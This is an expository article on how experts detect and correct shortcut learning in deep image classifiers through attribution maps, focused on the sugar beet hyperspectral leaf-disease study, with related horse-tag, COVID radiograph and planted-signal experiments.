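# Right for the wrong scientific reasons: how experts revise deep networks through their explanations

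## Correct predictions made for wrong reasons

A deep neural network learns to map inputs, such as photographs, to outputs, such as labels, by adjusting its numerical weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Training does not constrain how the network gets from input to output, so the network can give correct answers by using a feature of the data that is irrelevant to the question its users are asking. Since about 2017, researchers have built methods that let a subject expert find such a wrong reason in an explanation of the network's predictions, feed back a correction, and retrain the network. It is harder to establish whether the retrained network has stopped using the wrong feature.

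A well-documented example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised the benchmark's horses very well. They computed how much each pixel contributed to the label "horse", and on some pictures the high scores were concentrated on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after the team cut the tag out of its picture, and it labelled a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto that picture. Researchers had used the benchmark for most of a decade without noticing this problem.

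That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local image patterns and feeds them to a linear classifier. A deep network in the same study, first trained on a far larger image collection, gave virtually the same output with and without the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that pad a photograph out to a square. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained another deep network on five of the PASCAL classes, and it did use the tag to recognise horses.

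A model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons shows what researchers call Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions, Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. People tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which was his cue to stop. Von Osten did not know he was giving this cue. Pfungst found it by removing it, whereas more sums from the same questioner would have produced more correct answers without revealing how Hans got them.

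In most machine-learning papers, a confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the training set but is irrelevant to the scientific question. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a confounder. Statisticians use "confounder" more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends reserving the word for that meaning, but work on revising models through their explanations developed using the looser sense. The survey also separates confounders by origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so a model can classify bird photographs by their backgrounds. Others, like the horse tags, come from data collection. In both cases, whether a feature is a confounder depends on the question. A water background is irrelevant to someone who wants to identify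 a bird by its body but relevant to someone studying habitats, and the images don't show which purpose the user has in mind.

### Why held-out accuracy misses a shortcut

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, a portion of the dataset that they set aside before training. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It does little against a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same source and the confounder goes with the label there as well. If $P$ is the distribution that produced the dataset, held-out accuracy estimates

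$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)=y\,],$$

the chance that model $f$ gives the right label $y$ for an input $x$ drawn from $P$. Two rules that match the label equally often under $P$ get the same score, whatever features they use. They come apart only under some other distribution in which the confounder and the label no longer travel together.

The PASCAL tags appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets. The Fisher vector model reached an average precision of 80.45% on horses, against 81.60% for the deep network. The deep network led by twelve points on average across all twenty classes, so the near-tie on horses might have looked suspicious, but the two models were also close on sofas and chairs.

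Held-out accuracy can even rank two models in the wrong order. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained two versions of a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. They trained one on the original posts and the other on posts from which they had removed many words that would not help elsewhere. One such word was "Posting", which came from the message headers and occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. The version trained on the original posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% to 69.0%).

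Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how much a confounder can reduce test accuracy. They added a small grey square to one corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored only 55% on this one, after reaching 99.6% in training. The researchers could detect the problem because they had planted the confounder and knew how to break its link with the label. A biologist with a new dataset has no such test set and cannot build one before identifying the confounder. Explanations of the network's predictions are a way to identify it.

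### How explainers score an input

An explainer is a method that explains a model's prediction. Most explainers in this field produce an attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels, dividing it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. Work on revising models relies more on the five explainers below.

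Input gradients are the simplest. For an input $x$ with components $x_1,\dots,x_D$ and a model that gives class $c$ the score $f_c(x)$, the map consists of the derivatives

$$g_d(x)=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_d}.$$

A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change in that pixel would move the score. Ross and colleagues note that gradients can be uninformatively small for inputs far from the model's decision boundary, where the model is confident. For example, a model with one input and the output $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ has a gradient of zero at $x=2$, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

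Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an uninformative input such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_d(x)=(x_d-x'_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_d}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2\times 0.5=1$, which equals the whole output. However, the map depends on the choice of baseline.

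Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on an inner layer of a convolutional network, the type of network most common for images. Such a network turns the picture into a stack of feature maps $A^1,A^2,\dots$, each a small grid recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of a feature map, averages over the map's $Z$ cells to get one weight per map, and adds the weighted maps together:

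$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. In the widely used VGG network, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the grid is detailed enough to separate a leaf from its background but too coarse to show fine structure.

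LIME, the explainer of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes many altered copies with a random selection of the parts greyed out or deleted. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

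Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts it kept, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many parts can have a non-zero weight. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different maps. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain a single prediction by a large image network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

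Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced for convolutional networks, covers one patch $p$ of the image at a time and measures how much the class score falls, $f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus p})$. Of the five methods, it is the most similar to how Pfungst tested Hans.

An input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while occlusion measures the effect of removing part of it. A model can respond strongly to one of these changes and hardly at all to the other.

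### The interactive loop

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a training loop in which the model shows predictions with explanations and a person corrects both. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built it on active learning, an older method in which the program chooses the examples that a human annotator should label. The loop starts with a model fitted to a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and then repeats five steps:

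1. Select an input from the pool, usually one whose label would be informative.
2. Predict its label with the current model.
3. Explain the prediction with an explainer such as LIME.
4. Show the input, the prediction and the explanation to the user, who corrects whatever is wrong.
5. Add the corrected example to the training data and refit the model.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out. Early on, the model fits badly and its explanations can mislead the user, so Teso and Kersting suggest withholding them for the first few rounds.

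In step 4, the user responds to one of three cases. If the model is right for the right reasons, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. The loop also treats the explanation as wrong, but the user doesn't have to correct it. If the model is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the parts of the input that the explanation identifies as important but the user believes are irrelevant. The program can turn those marks into altered training examples or a penalty on the model's explanations.

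In ordinary active learning, users can only give the model labels, so they have no way to correct a model that predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model relies on the source tag in a horse picture to give "horse" a probability of 0.99. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.01, so confirming the label changes the weights very little. That small change may well strengthen the model's reliance on the tag, since the tag helps to predict the label.

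Collecting more labels does not help either, as long as the confounder still matches the label. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. Every label fitted both rules, so no number of further labels from that dataset could have distinguished them. The network learned the corner rule each time the researchers retrained it from a new random start, even though they wanted the other one. Labels do help when the data contains exceptions, such as a tagged picture with no horse in it. The model then makes a visible mistake, which the user can correct by giving the right label. PASCAL had plenty of untagged horses, which did not prevent the shortcut, but it lacked tagged pictures of other things.

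### What the loop takes for granted

Schramowski and colleagues note that XIL assumes both that faithful explanations can be computed and that the user's feedback is faithful. They consider computing faithful explanations an open research problem, particularly for deep networks, and they concede that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction. If an expert marks a relevant region as irrelevant, the model will learn to ignore evidence.

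An explanation's plausibility is easily confused with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a person expects, while faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, a LIME map of the prediction marked the snow. The map was faithful to the model but implausible as an account of how to recognise a wolf. A map marking the animal's muzzle would have been plausible but unfaithful. Seeing the faithful explanations helped people judge the classifier. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning,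 10 trusted it before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

A user in the XIL loop sees only the explanation map, so they can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. Ross and colleagues noted that constraining the explanations should change the model's behaviour *if* the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully, but this condition can fail. In one of their own tests, they combined iris flower measurements with breast tumour measurements. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it had clearly been using them. LIME nevertheless identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. A user who regarded the flower measurements as the confounder would have found nothing to correct in this explanation.

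If retraining with a penalty pushes the importance scores for snow towards zero, the model may have stopped using snow, or it may still use snow in a way the explainer no longer detects. The new map looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires testing the model's reliance on the feature, which is how much its output changes when the feature changes, or examining its mechanism, which is the internal computation that turns input into output.

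### How the method came together

The idea of correcting a model through its explanations predates its use on deep networks. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace it to EluciDebug, a program that showed people which words a simple statistical model used to sort their email and let them adjust each word's weight. Deep networks can't be adjusted this way because no single weight stands for a word or a patch of an image. In 2017, Ross and colleagues instead had experts mark irrelevant parts of the input and penalised the network's input gradients there during training. Teso and Kersting, in work released as a preprint in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019, put the correction into an interactive loop and made it work for any classifier by generating altered training examples. Also in 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues showed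 that shortcuts had gone unnoticed in a standard benchmark, but they offered no method for removing them from a trained model. Schramowski and colleagues combined these approaches in 2020. They searched a network's explanations for shortcuts much as Lapuschkin's group had, and moved the gradient penalty from the input to the last convolutional layer. They tested the loop on a real scientific problem, detecting leaf disease in sugar beet, where a network had reached 99% accuracy largely by using the gel on which the leaf samples lay.

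## The sugar beet study

Plant phenotyping is the measurement of plants' observable traits, such as resistance to disease. Schramowski's team of computer scientists and plant scientists wanted a network that could recognise sugar beet leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*. This fungus causes Cercospora leaf spot, the crop's most destructive leaf disease. Hänßler (2020) reports in *Trust in AI but not blindly*, the university's own account of the work, that the group in Darmstadt had spent several years on software to detect infestations before the human eye can. Such software is hard to check because nobody can identify the symptoms it should be using.

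### Leaf discs on agar

Schramowski and colleagues sprayed beet plants with fungal spores and kept them in plastic bags at 100% humidity for 48 hours. The first symptoms appeared nine days after the spraying. The team took leaves on that day and on days 14 and 19, and punched out discs two centimetres across. They placed each disc on agar, a gel containing sugar and other additives, and imaged it once a day for five days. Discs from untreated plants served as healthy controls.

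The team used a hyperspectral camera, which measured the light reflected at each pixel in steps of 2 to 3 nm, from 380 nm (violet) to 1010 nm (near infrared). An ordinary colour photograph stores only three numbers per pixel. Each hyperspectral image is a cube of data with two dimensions of space and one of wavelength. The team also made colour (RGB) images by taking three wavelengths from each cube, so the two datasets show the same discs on the same agar and differ only in spectral detail.

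The dataset had 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of inoculated ones. (The article puts the healthy share at about 26%, but its counts give 21%.) Roughly half of the inoculated samples had visible leaf spots. The rest looked healthy to a person, at least in colour. The label records whether the team inoculated the plant, not the state of the disc, so some "inoculated" discs may have contained very little fungus.

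The same disc could appear in up to five images, so the team put all images of a disc in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a network could have memorised individual leaves and recognised them again a day later. The split did not prevent a network from using the agar, which surrounded the discs in both sets.

### A suspicious accuracy

The team trained one network on each kind of image. For the colour images they adapted a VGG network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. For the cubes they built a network with three-dimensional filters, which respond to patterns across wavelengths as well as across the picture. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

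$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{healthy images recognised}}{\text{all healthy images}}+\frac{\text{inoculated images recognised}}{\text{all inoculated images}}\right).$$

Plain accuracy would make a poor classifier look good on this dataset. A rule that labels every disc as inoculated is right for 79% of the images, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

Over five training runs, each with a quarter of the data held out, the hyperspectral network averaged 99%. The colour network averaged 89% according to the article's table and 88% according to its text. Someone who called a disc inoculated only when it had visible spots would get all the healthy discs right and about half of the inoculated ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Both networks did much better, so they were probably using something that people do not see on the leaf. The accuracy figures could not rule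 out that this was an early sign of infection, which is what the project was looking for.

The team therefore computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images and clustered them by similarity. The hyperspectral network's maps fell into two groups, one for each answer. They marked large areas of the leaf on discs that it classed as healthy, but the agar on discs that it classed as inoculated, even when leaf spots were clearly visible. The colour network was less consistent. *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the article, reported that this network's maps marked the spots when they were clearly visible, and often the agar when they were not.

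The agar could help a network only if it differed between the two classes. The team averaged the spectra of 100 agar pixels from plates with healthy discs and 100 from plates with inoculated discs, and the two curves differed. They think the hyperspectral network used the agar more heavily because its input had far more spectral detail to reveal that difference.

The article does not explain why the agar differed. It may have come from different batches, or infected tissue may have released something into it. If the tissue caused the difference, the agar would be evidence of infection, but only in a laboratory, since beets in a field do not grow on agar. Either way, the agar is a confounder, because the plant scientists wanted to know what the disease does to the leaf.

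### One rule for every image

A plant physiologist examined the first network's predictions and maps and judged that the background is always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team therefore made a mask for every image, with 0 on the leaf tissue and 1 everywhere else. They added a penalty on attributions in the masked area, computed at the network's last convolutional layer. The masks ruled out the background without specifying which parts of the leaf should matter. Schramowski and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the expert is unsure of the right reasons, as with discs in the early stages of disease.

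The researchers trained the "revised" network from the same initial weights as the first, with an extra term in the loss, rather than continuing to train the first network. The project's code repository, ml-research's *XIL*, lists the commands for both runs, which differ only in the options that switch on the masks, set the penalty's strength to 20 and weight the penalty by class. The revised networks needed 200 to 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 100 for the originals.

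The experiment simulated the interactive loop. The expert made a single judgement about the background instead of correcting explanations one image at a time, and the team had complete masks for all the images before retraining began. The experiment therefore tests what a penalty can do with perfect, consistent feedback. It does not show how many images a plant scientist would have to correct by hand, which the article lists as an open issue.

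With a tissue mask for every image, the team could also have deleted the background before training. *Determining Mosaic Resilience in Sugarcane Plants using Hyperspectral Images* (2025) did this for another crop disease. The researchers marked the plant by hand in several images, trained a simple classifier to tell plant pixels from background pixels by their spectra, and used it to cut the plants out of all the other images. They then trained models to rate the disease. Unlike a penalty, deleting the background guarantees that a network cannot use the colour of the agar.

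Schramowski and colleagues answer that preprocessing requires the user to know the right reasons in advance, whereas an interactive user can explore the reasons the model has learned. This is a good argument for explaining the first network, since the maps drew attention to the agar. It is a weaker argument for the penalty, because by then the expert had ruled out the whole background. The penalty does have a practical advantage, because the finished network can take uncut images, while a network trained on cut-out leaves needs every new leaf cut out first.

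### What changed after retraining

The revised hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy of 95%, four percentage points below the original. Its maps now highlighted only the leaf. They covered nearly all of the tissue in healthy discs, but often only small areas in inoculated discs, including the leaf spots that the first network's maps had mostly missed. The network still recognised inoculated discs without visible symptoms, relying mainly on wavelengths beyond those in the colour images. If it was using only the leaf, it was detecting infections that people cannot see.

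The maps are weak evidence that this condition holds. The penalty acts on gradients at the same layer from which Grad-CAM computes its maps, so training directly pushed the maps off the background. The team also chose the penalty's strength by looking at the resulting explanations, so the maps are not an independent test of the result. If the maps had still highlighted the agar at a strength of 20, the team would presumably have tried another value.

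The same procedure failed on the colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1000 and found none that gave acceptable explanations in every run. The 87% they report for the revised colour network comes from a strength of 1, and they mark it with an asterisk because the network still based some decisions on the background. They also found individual images where the map highlighted the leaf before the correction and the background after it.

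Their explanation is that colour images provide less useful information about the leaf. They leave out the wavelengths that best distinguish healthy from inoculated tissue, and half of the inoculated discs have no visible spots. The network is trained to predict the labels correctly, and if the leaf does not contain enough information to do so, using the agar remains the best way to reduce the loss. A penalty can only steer a network towards the right evidence when the data contains such evidence. The team concede that removing a wrong reason without losing accuracy may not always be possible.

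In the colour experiment, balanced accuracy fell only from 89% to 87% after the correction, partly because the correction had not fully worked. The accuracy figures alone don't show that it was incomplete.

### Replacing the background

The best test would have used leaves whose background had no connection with the disease. The team had no such images, so they replaced everything except the leaf tissue in the hyperspectral test images with a constant value for each wavelength. They made two versions, one using the average of the background in the training images and the other using the average of the full training images, leaf included. They then ran the original and revised networks on the altered images without further training.

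| Test images | Original network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of full images | 50% | 82% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the penalty changed what the network relied on as well as its explanation maps, because it tests reliance directly, without an explainer. The original network lost 18 points with one filling and 49 with the other, while the revised network lost 8 and 13. The revised network did better than the original on both altered test sets, although it had done worse on the unaltered images.

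The original network must have learned a good deal about the leaf as well as the agar, even though its maps for inoculated discs lay on the agar. In each of the two altered test sets, a constant filling gives every image the same background, so the background's colour cannot help separate the classes. A network that had learned only about agar would have scored 50% on both sets, but the original network scored 81% on one of them.

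With the other filling, accuracy fell to 50%. Both fillings remove the same information, so the further loss of 31 points must come from the values that the team put in. An average over leaf and agar resembles neither, and the network had never seen a leaf surrounded by it. A network scores 50% when it puts every image in the same class, and the strange background may have had nearly that effect. The network was still relying on the background, which overrode whatever the leaf showed. But the drop is partly a reaction to an unnatural image, so it is weaker evidence of how the network used real agar. Schramowski and colleagues caution that when test images differ in kind from training images, a change in accuracy may be an artefact of the altered data.

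The same doubt applies to the revised network's losses of 8 and 13 points. It may still have used the agar to some extent, or it may have used only the leaf and made errors because of the artificial edge where the tissue meets a flat filling. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities. Swapping real agar between healthy and inoculated discs would be more informative, because the background would then look natural but point to the wrong answer. The correction also helped less with the more realistic filling, the average background. It gained six points there, and the article's table gives only the average of the five runs, not their variation.

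Another limit is that every altered image still shows a leaf disc from the same experiment. The masks exclude wrong reasons only in the background, not in the leaf. For example, the inoculated plants spent two days in humid plastic bags. If the untreated plants did not, their leaves could differ for reasons unrelated to the fungus. A network that used this difference would still produce maps on the tissue and pass the background test. Hänßler describes the corrected network as drawing the right conclusions for the right reasons. The results support the more modest claim that the hyperspectral network came to depend much less on one wrong reason.

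### Later work on the same leaves

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, returned to the plant data with a different network and compared several ways of using the masks. They too lacked a test set from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of the test images with the average pixel of the training set. (They write that Schramowski's team had found standard models to perform poorly outside the laboratory. That team had only warned that this might happen.)

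They reported the average accuracy over the two classes (balanced accuracy) and the lower of the two class accuracies. The last column adds the higher one, calculated from these two numbers.

| Training method | Average | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.3% | 54.8% | 87.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 72.4% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Training on worst-case backgrounds | 79.8% | 78.5% | 81.1% |
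| Bounds over a range of backgrounds, plus the gradient penalty | 81.7% | 80.1% | 83.3% |

The gradient penalty raised the worse class by 13 points and lowered the better class by 11, which made the errors more even but hardly changed the average. The methods in the last two rows improved the average by 8 to 10 points. The method in the third row searches for the background change that most increases the network's loss, and trains the network to give the correct label despite that change. The method in the fourth row instead calculates how far the output could move over a range of backgrounds.

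Heo and colleagues attribute the penalty's weakness to its being local, meaning that it limits only the network's response to tiny changes around the training images. Suppose that the agar had a brightness of 0.2 around every healthy disc and 0.8 around every inoculated one, and that a network classified a disc as inoculated whenever the brightness exceeded 0.5. Its output would be flat at 0.2 and at 0.8, so the gradient and the penalty would be zero on every training image, even though the network used only the agar. Heo and colleagues show mathematically, for a simpler kind of model, that zero gradients at the training points protect against larger changes only if the model is forced to be very smooth everywhere. Such smoothing can also suppress useful features. On the plant images, the penalised network's maps did lie on the leaf, but only on a small part of it.

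The comparison somewhat favours the methods that alter backgrounds during training, because a network trained on strange backgrounds should do better on a test made up of them, regardless of how much it would rely on real agar. Heo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, calling it unsurprising that nearly every method beat the uncorrected network on such a test. Their results are also not directly comparable with the 2020 figures, because the networks differ and the 2020 penalty acted on a deep layer, while theirs acted on the input. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a penalty that produces clean maps has removed all of a network's dependence on the agar.

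Few studies in plant science are comparable to the sugar beet study. A 2023 review, *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping*, found that the field had not yet studied explainable AI well. In one of the more careful tests since then, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) compared several explanation methods on images of diseased and damaged cereal grains for which the researchers had annotations of the affected areas. They also rotated, shifted and rescaled the images and measured how stable the explanations were relative to the classifier's output. A score below 1 meant that the explanations were less stable. For grains with pink fusarium, a fungal disease, plain gradients scored 0.36 under rotation and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.70. Turning a grain slightly could therefore change the explanation noticeably, even when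 the classifier's output changed much less.

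## How an expert finds a wrong reason

An expert usually searches for a wrong reason in four stages: looking at the attribution maps of single predictions, grouping the maps of many predictions to find recurring patterns, forming a hypothesis about a suspicious feature, and testing it by inserting the feature into some inputs or removing it from others. A single map can show that a network used a source tag on one photograph, but it takes grouped maps to show how common that pattern is. Only the last stage directly measures how much the network relies on the feature.

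### Sorting maps into strategies

Nobody can look through thousands of maps with equal care. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for one class by similarity:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of the class. The original study used layer-wise relevance propagation, while the sugar beet team clustered Grad-CAM maps.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin's team laid a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each map and added up the scores in each cell. Grids with 5, 10 or 50 cells a side gave much the same results.
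3. Link each map to its $k$ most similar maps, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 7 for 1,000 maps). This produces a nearest-neighbour graph.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many clusters there are.
5. Assign each map to a cluster by running a standard clustering method on the matrix's eigenvectors. Steps 3 to 5 together are known as spectral clustering.
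6. Plot the maps in two dimensions with a method such as t-SNE, which places similar items close together, and look at examples from each cluster.

The eigenvalues in step 4 count clusters for the following reason. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the matrix of these values, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix holding the number of links of each map. The matrix in question is the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$, and for any vector $v$ with one entry per map,

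$$v^\top L v=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

This sum is zero only if linked maps have equal entries in $v$, so that $v$ is constant across each connected piece of the graph. A graph in four separate pieces has four independent vectors like this, so $L$ has exactly four eigenvalues of zero. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which raise some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero, but the jump to the next eigenvalue remains visible until the clusters overlap heavily.

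The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The clusters corresponded to four strategies, in which the model relied on a horse with its rider, the hurdles of a show-jumping course, the source tag on upright pictures, or the source tag on wide ones. Neither the pictures nor the deep network's maps formed such clusters, so the clusters came from how the Fisher vector model used the pictures.

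The tag probably formed two clusters because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, and the tag appears in a different place on upright and wide pictures. If a confounder can appear anywhere, the user can take the Fourier transform of each map before step 3 and keep only the magnitudes. Moving a pattern across the map hardly changes the magnitudes, so maps with the same pattern in different places become similar.

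SpRAy also helped Lapuschkin's team find a shortcut they had missed when they inspected the deep network's maps for all twenty PASCAL classes by hand. The network used the padding around aeroplane pictures. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps, which led the team to look at that class again. With a version of $L$ that adjusts for the number of links, users can compare classes of different sizes and inspect the most clearly divided ones first.

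Later work has largely kept the method. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted it to larger datasets by plotting the eigenvectors instead of the original similarities. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried it on handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for zeros split into two clean clusters, one for a strategy based on colour and one for a strategy based on shape.

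A person has to look at the clusters and decide which strategy is wrong. The method works best on shortcuts that a network uses for only some images of a class. If a network used the same shortcut for every image, the maps would form a single cluster with no gap. Clustering also cannot recover a feature that the explainer did not mark.

### Testing a suspicion on chest radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network and examined the reasons for its predictions. Like the published models, it was trained on images from two sources. The 408 positive images came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online material, and the 112,120 negative images came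 from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

The network lost half its predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Its attribution maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the image edges, the outline of the heart, and the letters that radiographers place on a film to show left and right. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

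The team also trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive, and the reverse. Training pushes such a network to change everything that distinguishes the two sets, including features that an attribution map might miss. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed letters and altered the image borders. The original classifier reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, so the changes covered most of the features it used.

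The team then tested the letters directly by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. Each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class its new marker came from. Because a network may react to the pasting itself, the team also swapped random patches of the same size as a control, and this changed the output significantly less. In another test, moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture raised the predicted odds. This suggests that the network had also learned how patients in the two sources stood or lay.

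When researchers cannot edit a feature convincingly, they can compare images with and without it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network meant to detect collapsed lungs can perform well by detecting the drain, but this is not useful because patients with drains have already been diagnosed. Performance on two large datasets fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. This is consistent with a shortcut, but the remaining untreated cases may also be milder and harder to see.

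Lapuschkin's team had the same difficulty with the horse pictures. Both of their models recognised horses more often when the picture contained a hurdle, which suggested that both used hurdles. The maps supported this only for the Fisher vector model. The deep network's maps marked the horse and the rider's knees, and photographs of jumping horses tend to show the animal from the front, in a tall, narrow pose that the network recognised well. Comparing groups of images can therefore point to a feature that only accompanies the one the model uses.

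### When nobody knows what to look for

DeGrave's team had some idea what to expect, because an earlier study had found that networks detect pneumonia partly from text on radiographs. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what the confounder might be. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, grade arthritis from knee radiographs, and identify dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted one of three signals in the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

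To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. For a network $f$, a signal $c$ and the class $j$ that went with it in training, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=\Pr\big[\,f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\,\big],$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal and $x+c$ is the same image with the signal added. In words, it is the share of images outside class $j$ that the network moves into class $j$ once the signal appears. The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The experiment thus compared clear cases. A network with a score of 0.4, which may be more typical of accidental shortcuts, belonged to neither group.

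They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hand radiographs, the table gives the range across four explainers: input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values as it passes gradients back).

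| What the researchers compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal (images with the signal) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious network's map with normal network's map (images without the signal) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious network's map with normal network's map (images with the signal) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row measures detection when the user already has the right images. The explainers marked the tag fairly well but almost entirely failed to mark the blur. That failure matters for scientific images, where differences in focus or lighting are at least as likely as a printed tag.

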